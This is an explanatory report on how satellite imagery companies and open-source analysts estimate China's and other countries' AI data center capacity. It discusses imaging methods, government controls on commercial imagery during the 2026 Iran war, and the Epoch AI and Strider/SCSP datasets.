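# Commercial satellite companies and open-source analysts as sources of intelligence on foreign AI computing capacity

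## What is foreign compute intelligence, and who gathers it?

Foreign compute intelligence is the work of finding out how much AI computing capacity another country has, where the machines are and who uses them. Developers train and run large AI models on specialized chips, which they install by the tens of thousands in data centers. These are big, mostly flat-roofed buildings with heavy power connections and, usually, rows of cooling equipment outside, features that are visible in satellite photographs. Government agencies study such photographs largely in secret, but in recent years think tanks, journalists and independent researchers have begun doing some of the same work publicly, with images that anyone can buy. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of 96 large AI data centers, most of them in the United States. Public work on foreign rivals is nearly always about China.

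### Why count a rival's chips?

Compute, the capacity of AI chips to perform calculations, limits how large a model a country can train and how many copies of it the country can run. It is also one of the few parts of a foreign AI program that outsiders can hope to measure, because a data center that needs as much power as a city is harder to hide than a model. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec pointed out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China operates models nobody abroad can inspect, so the real gap with American models may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

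The more immediate reason is export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The people who write those rules need to know what China already has and what it can make itself. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* covers a letter from John Moolenaar, who heads the House of Representatives' panel on China. He wanted the export limit set just above the best chip China can produce in volume, and raised as Chinese production improves. That rule would require a current estimate of Chinese production.

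Enforcing looser export rules also requires intelligence. Chung argued in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (2025), also published by the think tank CNAS (2025), that the narrower the rules become, the more enforcement depends on knowing who holds the permitted chips and what they do with them. He wrote that US enforcement mostly investigates and punishes violations after the chips have gone.

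Compute is only an input, though. The Cipher Brief's article argues that armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage, so a lead of a few months in models or the chips behind them would have almost no military significance. If that is right, even a perfect chip count would not answer the main military question, which is whether a country can turn its AI into an advantage on the battlefield.

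### One question that is really five

Asking how much compute China has means asking where its data centers are, how much power they have, which chips they hold, who uses those chips, and for what. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill and not yet law, covers these questions almost one by one. It would require the administration to report China's total AI computing capacity, the chips and servers of the five most capable Chinese entities, the countries and companies that supplied them, and the location, energy capacity and computing capacity of the data centers. The administration would also have to describe the clusters behind each leading Chinese model and how the developer gets access to them. The idea has met little opposition so far. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill for a report on China's AI capabilities by 47 votes to 0, according to Roll Call's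 *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

These questions need separate answers because a good answer to one can mislead analysts about the next. For example, a site with more power can have less computing capacity. The largest site by power in Epoch AI's database is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts, but Colossus 2 in Memphis has more computing capacity with 946 megawatts. The Memphis site provides about 50% more computing capacity per megawatt because the two owners use different chips.

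The users of an AI supercomputer may be in a different country from the machine. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), about 75% of AI supercomputer performance was in the United States and 15% in China, but the paper cautions that many of the systems are open to remote customers through cloud services. Counting by location therefore understates the computing power available to Chinese firms when they rent clusters abroad, and would overstate it if foreign customers rented capacity in China.

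### Units and terms

Adding up unlike chips requires a common unit, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second and divides by the H100's:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak 8-bit operations per second per chip}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

Nvidia designed the H20, for example, for China after Washington barred stronger chips. Tom's Hardware puts the H100 at 3.3 to 6.69 times the speed of the H20 on AI number formats. If the top of that range is the ratio of peak 8-bit speeds, one H20 performs about 2.96 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and counts as 0.15 H100 equivalents (H100e). A hall with 20,000 H20s therefore holds about 3,000 H100e.

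That figure measures only peak arithmetic. The H20 also has strong high-bandwidth memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model, a point Moolenaar's letter singled out. A hall of H20s answering users' queries probably does more useful work than its rating of 3,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) suggests. H100e works reasonably well for adding up chips but less well for comparing what two countries can do with them.

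IT power is the electrical power available to a data center's computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. Epoch AI's 96 sites have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power but need 19.6 gigawatts in total, about 30% more. A developer who announces a "500-megawatt" data center may mean either IT power or total power. At Epoch AI's ratio, a site with 500 megawatts of total power has only about 385 megawatts for its computers, so an analyst who treats all 500 as IT power overstates the site's compute by about 30%. Both figures measure capacity, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

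Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is drawn from material anyone may lawfully obtain, including purchased satellite images. Geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) is drawn from images and location data about activity on the ground. The two overlap, so a researcher who buys a satellite image of a data center and counts its chillers is producing both.

### The American agencies

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) runs U.S. spy satellites and buys commercial images. Its outgoing director said the office now uses AI to acquire, build and launch its systems faster, as Machi reported in *Intelligence Agencies Accelerate AI Push for Satellite Data*. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyzes the images. It is a combat support agency, so it serves military commands first, but it may also serve the National Security Council and civilian departments (NGA, 2025).

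The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) combines imagery with reports from human sources and other secret material, and writes broader assessments for the president and senior officials. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies and issues judgments on behalf of them all. In its public threat assessment of March 2026, the ODNI called China the United States' most capable competitor in AI.

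The Commerce Department decides on export licenses and enforces the controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security. It has the most direct need for information about Chinese compute, but it depends on others for much of the intelligence. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told Commerce to work more closely with the intelligence agencies on where chips are being diverted, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a proposed provision that would require the Director of National Intelligence to deliver a risk analysis at least 90 days before Commerce licenses an export of AI technology.

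### From photograph to policy

Using satellite images to inform a decision in Washington takes five kinds of work: collecting the images, identifying a site, estimating its computing capacity, judging what that capacity means, and applying that judgment to the decision.

People without a security clearance can now collect this intelligence. Epoch AI buys archived high-resolution images through a reseller and also pays for tasking, which means ordering a satellite to photograph a chosen place. It uses free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites to see when land is cleared and roofs go up. Those images have a resolution of ten meters per pixel, which is too coarse to show a fan but good enough to show a building the size of several football fields.

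Identifying a data center is harder, because from above it looks much like a warehouse. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation together. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In China the substation is often inside its own rectangular building, which makes it a weaker clue.

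Analysts disagree somewhat about how well outsiders can find sites this way. The Federation of American Scientists considers imagery poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch and much better at following construction. Epoch AI did find an Amazon campus in Madison County, Mississippi, by scanning the county for cleared land and comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana, but it already knew the county and the company from news reports. Someone searching for an unannounced site in China would start without either piece of information.

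Outsiders can also estimate capacity, within wide margins. Roughly, they count the cooling equipment, work out how much heat it can remove, infer the IT power from that, and then assume a type of chip. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all difficult to extract from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that nobody can see a chip through a roof, but defends broad estimates of capacity. In its example, xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the estimates from Epoch AI's method ran from about 200 to 500 megawatts, around a published expected figure of 300. Estimates that broad can distinguish a giant site from a medium-sized one, but would not show whether a particular shipment of smuggled chips had arrived.

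The official agencies' advantage should be largest in judgment. An analyst has to decide whose site it is, whether the tenant trains advanced models there or only serves an app, and whether the chips got there legally. Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it, because rental deals are often secret. Government analysts can also draw on intercepted communications and human sources. They work under formal analytic standards, which the Senate committee's bill would write into law. Outside groups make judgments too, and some are sweeping. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) presents China's building program as part of a state-directed campaign to dominate AI. Such judgments may well be right, but they rest on thinner evidence than the building counts they draw on.

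Only officials can refuse a license, open an investigation or change a rule. Outsiders can give them material, for example through NGA's Tearline website, which publishes unclassified imagery analysis by academics and nonprofit groups. NGA gives these contributors access to commercial data and advises them on methods, but leaves the conclusions to them. It says the site's purposes include having people in government cite and use the work.

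### How sharp pictures left government hands

During the Cold War, governments held the sharpest satellite images. Congress first tried to commercialize Landsat, the U.S. government's civil Earth-observation program, in 1984. *A Political History of U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing, 1984-2007* (Thompson, 2007) traces the disputes that followed, mostly over how selling high-resolution images on the open market would affect national security.

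The U.S. Congress' *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992* opened the way for private companies to operate imaging satellites and sell the images. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* reports that a 1994 presidential directive let companies launch satellites with a resolution of one meter or better. Restricting American firms would not have kept such images off the market for long. By 1999 a joint venture with a Russian firm was selling images with a resolution of 1.5 meters, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age*.

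The American company Space Imaging launched IKONOS on September 24, 1999. Its black-and-white images had a resolution of 80 centimeters and its color images 3.2 meters, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Celebrating IKONOS*. The first picture the company released, on October 12, showed part of the Mall in Washington.

IKONOS could have photographed a modern data center, but its images would have been too coarse to measure one well. Epoch AI measured cooling-tower fans 5.5 meters across at a Google site in Omaha, and a fan that size would have been only about seven pixels wide in IKONOS's sharpest images. The much smaller fans on an air-cooled chiller would have blurred together. Analysts generally need a resolution of 30 centimeters or finer to count those.

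The new industry earned less than its promoters had hoped, and the government became an important customer. By early 2002 the Pentagon was relying on IKONOS and a second commercial satellite, QuickBird, for routine unclassified images, which freed its own aging satellites for sensitive and urgent targets. This account comes from a vendor's blog post, DLT's *The Evolution of the U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Space Policy* (2010), so it deserves some caution.

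Growth since then has come largely from the number of satellites. Companies now launch small imaging satellites "by the hundreds", according to the US Geological Survey (USGS). A large constellation can photograph the same spot often, which is useful for tracking data centers because they are built in stages over months or years. Even the government now has more imagery than people can review by eye, and SpaceNews describes NGA's move to use machine learning across its whole analysis workflow.

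Foreign analysts can study these pictures too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April on MizarVision, a Chinese firm that had posted satellite images during the Iran war. A person in China's private defense industry told the paper that the firm uses AI to track American forces in publicly available Western imagery. Planet Labs, a large American satellite operator, said that MizarVision was not a client and that the images had not come from Planet's satellites.

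## What do satellite companies supply, and how far do governments control it?

Most public work on data centers uses optical images, which are daylight photographs taken from orbit. The main sellers are Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence), Planet Labs and BlackSky in the United States, and Airbus in Europe. Other companies sell radar images, and a British firm, SatVu, sells thermal images. The US government licenses the American companies and is their most important customer, so it has two ways of limiting what everyone else can buy. During the 2026 Iran war, it got Planet to withhold images of a whole region without issuing a legal order.

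### Optical images

Vantor and Airbus both sell images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters. At 50 centimeters an analyst can already identify a data center's halls, substations, backup generators and cooling towers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The finer images help mainly with air-cooled chillers, boxy units with a grid of small fans on top. A fan one meter across is a two-pixel smudge at 50 centimeters, but at 30 it is a little over three pixels wide, which is roughly enough for an analyst to count the fans. A miscount leads to an error in the estimate of the site's computing capacity.

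Cooling towers are easier to make out. The 5.5-meter fans at Google's Omaha site would be about 18 pixels wide at 30-centimeter resolution and 11 at 50-centimeter resolution. Higher resolution doesn't help when the equipment is indoors, as water-cooled chillers usually are.

Free Sentinel-2 images are often enough to date construction. Each pixel covers 100 square meters, so a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with an announced footprint of 100,000 square meters, fills about 1,000 pixels. The Federation of American Scientists followed the site from May 2024 to November 2025. The builder, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, so the announcement was accurate.

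Khazna's next claim, that the steel structures were complete by April 21, 2025, is less well supported. A sharper image from April 3 showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and the visible metal framework was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", as the Federation of American Scientists concedes. But the opening date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase. Anyone relying on the original press release would have counted Ajman's planned 100 megawatts more than a year early. Checking the claim about steel required sharper images than Sentinel-2's, which were good enough to date the groundbreaking and the roof.

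Some information is available only during construction. Images of an unroofed hall can show how the builder has laid out the floor, from which an analyst might estimate how many rows of racks it will hold, but someone has to photograph the site before the roof goes on. Planet has an advantage here because it photographs most of the world's land every day, whether or not anyone has ordered a picture. Its chief executive, Will Marshall, contrasted this with older satellites that photographed only places people already knew about, according to Asianet Newsable's *Planet Labs CEO Says Geopolitical Shifts, AI Are Reshaping Space Business*. An analyst who learns of a Chinese site late can search Planet's archive to find when work began. However, most of those daily images have a resolution of only about three meters, which is probably too coarse to show a floor layout.

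Satellite images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent high-resolution image typically costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. Airbus charges in the low hundreds for a single image, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). A think tank can easily afford one such image, but regular monitoring is much more expensive. One new image a month of 50 sites, at $500 each, would cost $300,000 a year. Public researchers therefore rely heavily on archived images, which are easier to get, and their maps will tend to lag behind construction.

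Cloud blocks optical images completely. Satellites usually pass often enough to get a clear view, although the wait can be long in rainy regions. A cloudy month matters little to an analyst following the construction of a data center that takes 18 to 30 months to build. It matters more to one trying to establish whether a particular row of chillers was in place by a particular date.

### Radar and heat

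A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses and builds a picture from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. ICEYE, Umbra and Capella Space sell radar images with a resolution well under a meter. Radar should be good at showing that a steel frame has gone up or that a site has changed since last month. It is probably worse for counting cooling fans, because the echoes from a crowded roof are hard to interpret.

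The sources' best evidence on radar comes from mapping war damage. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the investigative group Bellingcat used free radar data from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellite to map destruction in Iran and the Gulf. Detecting new buildings is a similar task. Still, the Federation of American Scientists lists radar monitoring of data centers as a subject for future research, so radar's value for that purpose is mostly an inference.

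Thermal images could show whether the machines in a data center are switched on, which optical images mostly cannot, because a finished data center looks much the same from above whether it is full or empty. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that heat from chillers, substations and cooling plants reveals when a site starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. SatVu's HotSat-2, launched on March 30, 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. At that resolution, even one of Google's big cooling fans is less than two pixels wide, but a bank of chillers should show up as a warm patch. Each scene covers 16 square kilometers, enough for a large campus.

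SatVu's claims warrant caution because the company made them in January 2026, when it had no working satellite. Its example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which its first satellite took before the camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. One image of a mine that was already running cannot show that SatVu would detect an AI data center starting up.

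SatVu also advertises monitoring "24/7, regardless of weather". Thermal cameras work at night, but cloud blocks thermal infrared light, so the claim about weather cannot be right for a camera in orbit. A single satellite also cannot watch a site continuously. SatVu wants to eventually have enough satellites for 20 visits a day.

Even a perfect thermal image would leave the chips unidentified, so heat would help analysts most by separating working sites from idle ones.

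### Buying a picture or buying a conclusion

Satellite companies increasingly sell conclusions, such as an alert that a building has grown or a count of the vehicles outside it, instead of images that customers must interpret themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis goes further and sells corporate clients a model of the whole data center industry, based partly on satellite images. This is convenient for customers, but it makes errors harder to find because other analysts must take a private model's numbers largely on trust, whereas they could recount the chillers in a published photograph.

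Vantor's *Gain Greater Visibility Into Data Center Development With Spatial Intelligence* (2026) offers images and analysis to investors, builders, data center operators and utilities. Vantor claims that its images can reveal progress before companies announce it, that its software detects equipment and changes automatically, and that a site's physical scale gives insight into its capacity. Vantor also suggests watching substations and power lines, because a finished hall can't operate without electricity. It illustrates this with a campus south of Paris that has its own 225-kilovolt substation. Its other examples are in Virginia, Mexico and Abu Dhabi, and none is in China.

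Neither Vantor nor SatVu cites an independent test of its data center monitoring. The Ajman study partly supports Vantor's more modest claim that images can expose an exaggerated progress report. But the study relied on a trained analyst examining Airbus and Sentinel-2 images, so it did not test Vantor's software. The Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection of data centers still mostly conceptual. Spotting changes at a known site is easier, and Vantor's software may well do it reliably, but the company has not published the error rates that would let outsiders judge.

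### What the US government buys

The two main American buyers split the market in roughly the same way. The NRO buys images, while NGA buys analysis through two five-year contracts, Luno A and Luno B. Luno A has ten vendors and a ceiling of $290 million, according to NGA (2024), and is meant to monitor economic and environmental activity and military capabilities around the world. Luno B has 13 vendors and a ceiling of $200 million, according to NGA (2025), and focuses more on economic, political and illegal activity. Planet is a vendor only on Luno B, while Airbus's American subsidiary is on both.

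A ceiling is only the most that NGA may spend. The vendors compete for separate delivery orders, and NGA (2025) had announced six of them by July 2025:

| Contract | Delivery order | Vendor | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luno A | Facility and Object Monitoring | Maxar Intelligence (now Vantor) | $3.5 million |
| Luno A | Feature ID | Electromagnetic Systems | $3.6 million |
| Luno A | Global Awareness Tracker | Ursa Space Systems | $13.8 million |
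| Luno A | Facility and Object Monitoring 2 | BlackSky | $24.4 million |
| Luno B | Almanac | NV5 Geospatial | $4.5 million |
| Luno B | TrueSight | Ursa Space Systems | $21 million |

The six orders total $70.8 million, about 14% of the combined ceiling. None mentions data centers. The largest, BlackSky's, pays for detecting objects such as aircraft, ships, ground equipment and railcars, along with changes at "specific areas of interest" that NGA does not identify.

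That omission is weak evidence of what NGA watches. Either facility-monitoring order could include data centers, since the contract covers economic activity and an agency has little reason to publish its targets. But the public orders don't support the claim that NGA is paying companies to track Chinese compute, because the objects NGA names are traditional military and transport ones.

### Licenses and shutter control

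Since 1992 every American company that operates an imaging satellite has needed a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The licenses include a provision known as shutter control, which lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons. Because such an order would go to a satellite company instead of a newspaper, it would be largely protected from challenges based on press freedom.

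The government has never formally used this power, according to Columbia Journalism Review. It came close in October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan. Only one commercial satellite could photograph the country at high resolution, and the Pentagon bought all the time available on it. This prevented anyone else from ordering pictures, without a ban that officials might have had to defend in court.

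Buying all the images would be much harder today, with hundreds of satellites in orbit, many of them foreign. A 2020 rule change weakened the US government's formal control over commercial images, on the grounds that foreign satellites can produce much of the same data. It required any restriction to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary.

The US government can also restrict access to images it has already bought. In March 2025 President Trump paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine, and the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial images that the US government had bought. The government needed no order under the satellite licenses to do this, because it was only ceasing to share its own purchases. Outside research groups that get their images through NGA, as contributors to the agency's Tearline website can, depend on the government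 in much the same way, unlike groups that buy their own.

Other governments can also ask companies to limit the images they release. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to restrict the distribution of images of its territory. So a company may agree to withhold images for a government that has no legal power over it, at least when that government is fighting a war and the company sympathizes. An American company seems very unlikely to do the same for China's data centers.

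### The Iran war restrictions

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 6 Planet imposed a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Within a week it had extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. Planet said it wanted to prevent adversaries from using its images to attack American and allied forces. It insisted the decision to restrict images was its own, according to Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*. Vantor also limited access to parts of the region and denied acting on orders, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

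On April 4, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region indefinitely, and that Planet would comply. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported that the policy applied to images taken since March 9. Planet would still release some pictures case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

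Vantor told Reuters that the US government had not contacted it, which seems to conflict with Planet's statement that the government had asked every provider. Officials may have seen no need to ask Vantor, because it already reserved the right to limit who could order new images of a war zone or buy old ones.

It is not clear how long the restrictions lasted. In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored its images of the Middle East. But in November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), citing the New York Times, described restrictions on wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. At the end of that month, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet was limiting images at the government's request, including those of Gaza and southern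 Lebanon. Planet may have reimposed the limits after July, or may never have lifted all of them.

Apart from a sincere worry about soldiers' lives, the most likely reason a company would comply with a voluntary request is money. Joseph Clark, a journalist at The Economist, said that satellite companies are very sensitive to pressure from Washington because it is their main customer, according to HeadTopics' *Satelliti e Iran*. Planet's defense and intelligence business grew by more than 50% in 2025, faster than the rest of the company. However, none of these accounts describes an official threatening to cancel a contract, so the financial pressure is an inference from who the companies' customers are.

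Congress may formalize the link between government contracts and control over satellite companies. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, starting with companies that regularly supply the government, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). The plan's supporters want tighter control over what those companies sell worldwide.

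### Can buyers go elsewhere?

During the Iran war, Iran apparently got around American restrictions on satellite images by using foreign suppliers. US officials said that Iran had obtained high-resolution images of an air base in Jordan from Chinese entities before it attacked the base on July 17 and killed three American soldiers, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed three troops*. Chinese officials demanded proof, and a White House official denied that outside help had improved Iran's ability to attack. The US officials' account may be wrong in its details, but the United States had already sanctioned Chinese companies in May for supplying Iran with images. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, said more generally that China can easily provide pictures of the areas that American companies withhold.

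Journalists and researchers also found inferior substitutes. They bought images from Airbus and from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany, and used free images from the Sentinel satellites. Washington Post reporters used pictures released by Iran, after checking them against older Planet images and low-resolution European ones. They found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, would normally have used recent American images, which would have made the analysis more precise and removed doubt about whether the pictures were genuine.

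The restrictions made open-source work slower and less precise but did not stop it. The delay mattered most, because investigators wanted images from the first one to three days after a strike, while the two sides were still disputing what had happened. Research on data centers rarely needs an answer that fast. If the US government restricted images of China, researchers could still follow construction with Sentinel-2 and buy sharper images from Airbus. Losing Planet's daily archive would be a greater loss, because it is the best way to find out when an unannounced site first appeared.

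Chinese companies could replace American ones as suppliers of images to Iran, but probably not to a think tank in Washington, because a Chinese firm would take an obvious risk by selling foreign analysts sharp images of China's own data centers. For research on Chinese compute, the realistic alternatives are suppliers in Europe and other countries friendly to the United States. The number of these suppliers should grow, because governments increasingly want their own satellites. Planet now builds satellites for Japan, Germany and Sweden and hands over control after launch. Those governments will decide what to do with the images and may not sell them.

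All the restrictions reported in 2026 concern war zones, and none covers China's data centers. But they have affected research on foreign compute, because the Gulf states are both a war zone and a major site of AI construction. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department decided to allow sales of advanced chips to the Emirates. Four months later, Planet began delaying images of the region, where analysts would look for the buildings to house the chips. A researcher following Ajman could have kept using images from Sentinel-2, and perhaps from Airbus, which declined to explain its policy on images of the region.

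Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) reports that the European Union has confirmed restrictions on its satellite images, and that an investigation documented a 24-hour delay in images of Gaza and the West Bank. A day's delay can matter a great deal when investigating an air strike, but it makes almost no difference to establishing the month in which a data center got its roof.

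## Who maps Chinese data centers in public, and from what sources?

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public map of the world's AI data centers, though it initially included no Chinese sites. The longest public list of Chinese sites comes from Strider, a private intelligence firm, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit, who compiled it mainly from Chinese-language sources. Consultancies, newsletters and trade outlets add further details. Analysts nearly always start with something a Chinese company or official chose to publish, then use satellite images to confirm and date it. They also rely heavily on one another's work, so two matching figures may come from the same source.

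### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI launched its database on November 4, 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. These sites held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 15% of the AI compute that customers had received worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 16, 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By the end of November, it covered 99 sites.

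The 44% is a rough estimate. Epoch AI's figure for November 6 was 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Nobody knows exactly how much AI compute exists, so Epoch AI compares the capacity at the sites it tracks with a total it estimates from chip sales. The percentage is also global, and most of the sites are American, so Epoch AI's coverage of China could be far lower.

Chinese sites arrived late. On June 5, 2026 Epoch AI's website had pages for 52 data centers, and only one of them, Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei in Hebei province, was in China. By August 25 there was also a page called Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, on a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to the data center company VNET. The database's change log, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, shows three more by early November: Huawei's campuses at Horinger and Wuhu, and Envision Galaxy in Ulanqab. That makes at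 least five Chinese sites, four of which Epoch AI apparently added after early June. Its estimates for them in early November were:

| Site | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 | 53,000 | 270 |
| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | 118 | 48,000 | 410 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |

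Together the five have about 337,000 H100e, less than a quarter of what Epoch AI credited to Colossus 2 alone by the end of November.

The last column varies threefold because Epoch AI assumes different chips at different sites. It assumes Huawei's Ascend 910C at VNET's campus. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* assumes Nvidia's H20, which does much less arithmetic per watt. If the assumed chip is wrong, the estimate of a site's compute would be far off even if the power figure were exact.

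On November 1 Epoch AI raised its estimate for the Wuhu campus from 76,000 to 97,000 H100 equivalents because more of the campus had come online. Five days later it cut the estimate to 53,000, because it now assumed far fewer Ascend 910Cs and added other Huawei models and 83,600 H20s. Its estimate of the power hardly changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Anyone who quoted Epoch AI's estimate on November 5 gave a figure 83% higher than the one it published the next day.

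The Chinese and American site counts are not directly comparable either. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to make its coverage more global, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also generally counts buildings within ten kilometers of each other as one site if they share an owner or operator. Horinger, for example, is a single entry with three separate zones, one of which lacks the cooling that AI work would need.

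Epoch AI describes itself as an independent nonprofit and also sells custom research and advisory services. It releases its data free under a license that lets anyone reuse them with credit, publishes its calculations for each site, and labels weaker claims about owners and users "likely" or "speculative". Outsiders can see the Wuhu revision only through its change log. Even so, a skeptic would be no better able than Epoch AI to learn which chips a Chinese site holds.

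### Strider and SCSP's list

Strider and SCSP started their June 2025 study from documents. It covers centers that Chinese-language sources call either an "intelligence computing center" (智算中心) or a "supercomputing center" (超算中心). Each center also needed a Chinese owner, a public announcement before March 2025, and an authoritative Chinese source linking it to machine learning or similar work. The study found 207 such centers, of which 106 were operational and 101 only announced. Two of the 207 are outside China, in Jakarta and in Pasig in the Philippines.

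Other counts differ widely, mostly because they define a center differently. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gave official 2023 totals of 60 intelligent computing centers, 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 other large data centers. An analyst at an institute affiliated with China's industry ministry counted more than 250 AI computing centers by mid-2024. Strider and SCSP describe the 250 inconsistently. In their summary, China had built or announced these centers, but in their main analysis, it had at least started construction on all of them. The difference is large because construction of an announced center may never be started.

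Strider and SCSP also give announcements generous weight in their own figures. If a project has several phases and one is running, they count the project as operational and enter its maximum planned capacity. The centers they list add up to more than 750 EFLOPS, where one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ calculations per second. China's official target for AI in 2025 was 105 EFLOPS. But about 395 of the 750 belongs to centers that had not opened, and an unknown part of the rest belongs to later phases of centers that had already opened. Strider and SCSP acknowledge this and expect many of the centers to take five to ten years to reach full capacity.

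The units are also inconsistent. The official target apparently refers to calculations with 32-bit numbers, while many AI centers advertise their speed with 16-bit numbers, which are less precise and faster to process. Strider and SCSP could seldom tell which a center used, so they added the figures together unadjusted. By their own conversion, the target of 105 is about 210 in 16-bit terms.

They conclude that China will exceed its target, and they were probably right, although the 750 figure doesn't establish it. If the operational centers' 350 is in 16-bit terms, about 60% of it would have to be running to reach the target of 210. In *China's AI compute centers* (2025), the consultant Mengying Tao reports official data that put China at 788 EFLOPS of 16-bit AI compute by June 2025, well past the target if the data are accurate.

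The total looks smaller in H100 equivalents. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second with 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit rate. If every center advertised its 16-bit speed, and if their chips also run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, then

$$\frac{750 \times 10^{18}}{0.99 \times 10^{15}} \approx 760{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

This is about half the compute of Colossus 2. If the figures were all 32-bit, Strider and SCSP's conversion would double the result to about 1.5 million, roughly equal to Colossus 2. That total includes everything planned.

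The 184 centers with a known capacity on Strider and SCSP's list total 760,000 H100e, or about 4,100 each. Epoch AI's smallest Chinese site has 32,000. Strider and SCSP list many modest centers in nearly every part of China, while Epoch AI lists a few very large ones. Strider and SCSP's list is useful for judging how widely local governments and companies have joined the building program, but much less so for judging who could train a leading model, which takes many chips working together.

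Strider and SCSP also looked for military links among the 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers they identified and those companies' parents, 856 organizations in all. They found that 88, about 10%, had ties to the armed forces, the arms industry or entities under US restrictions. A tie can be as slight as registering as a supplier to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which a company could do without selling it any computing. The 88 are also organizations, not data centers, so the figure doesn't show that the PLA uses a particular machine. The study has better evidence on the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which promotes its own "smart military" services, including drone development and database systems for the armed forces.

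Outsiders can check only part of the study. It explains its search terms and cites sources, but Strider contributed proprietary data. The study gives the number of centers with a known capacity as 184 in one passage and 170 in another, and the totals by status add up to 168. Outsiders can't tell which is right without the full dataset. Strider sells strategic intelligence, and SCSP exists to strengthen America's position in AI, so both have some interest in the program looking large.

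### How do analysts find a site?

Someone in China usually announces a new data center. VNET publicized its signing ceremony with the Ulanqab city government in March 2024, and satellite images show workers clearing the land late that month. An analyst who had read the announcement would have known the city, the company and roughly when to look. After that, the images become more useful than the press releases. They showed five buildings under construction in February 2025 and nine buildings by August, one of which Epoch AI judged to be operational.

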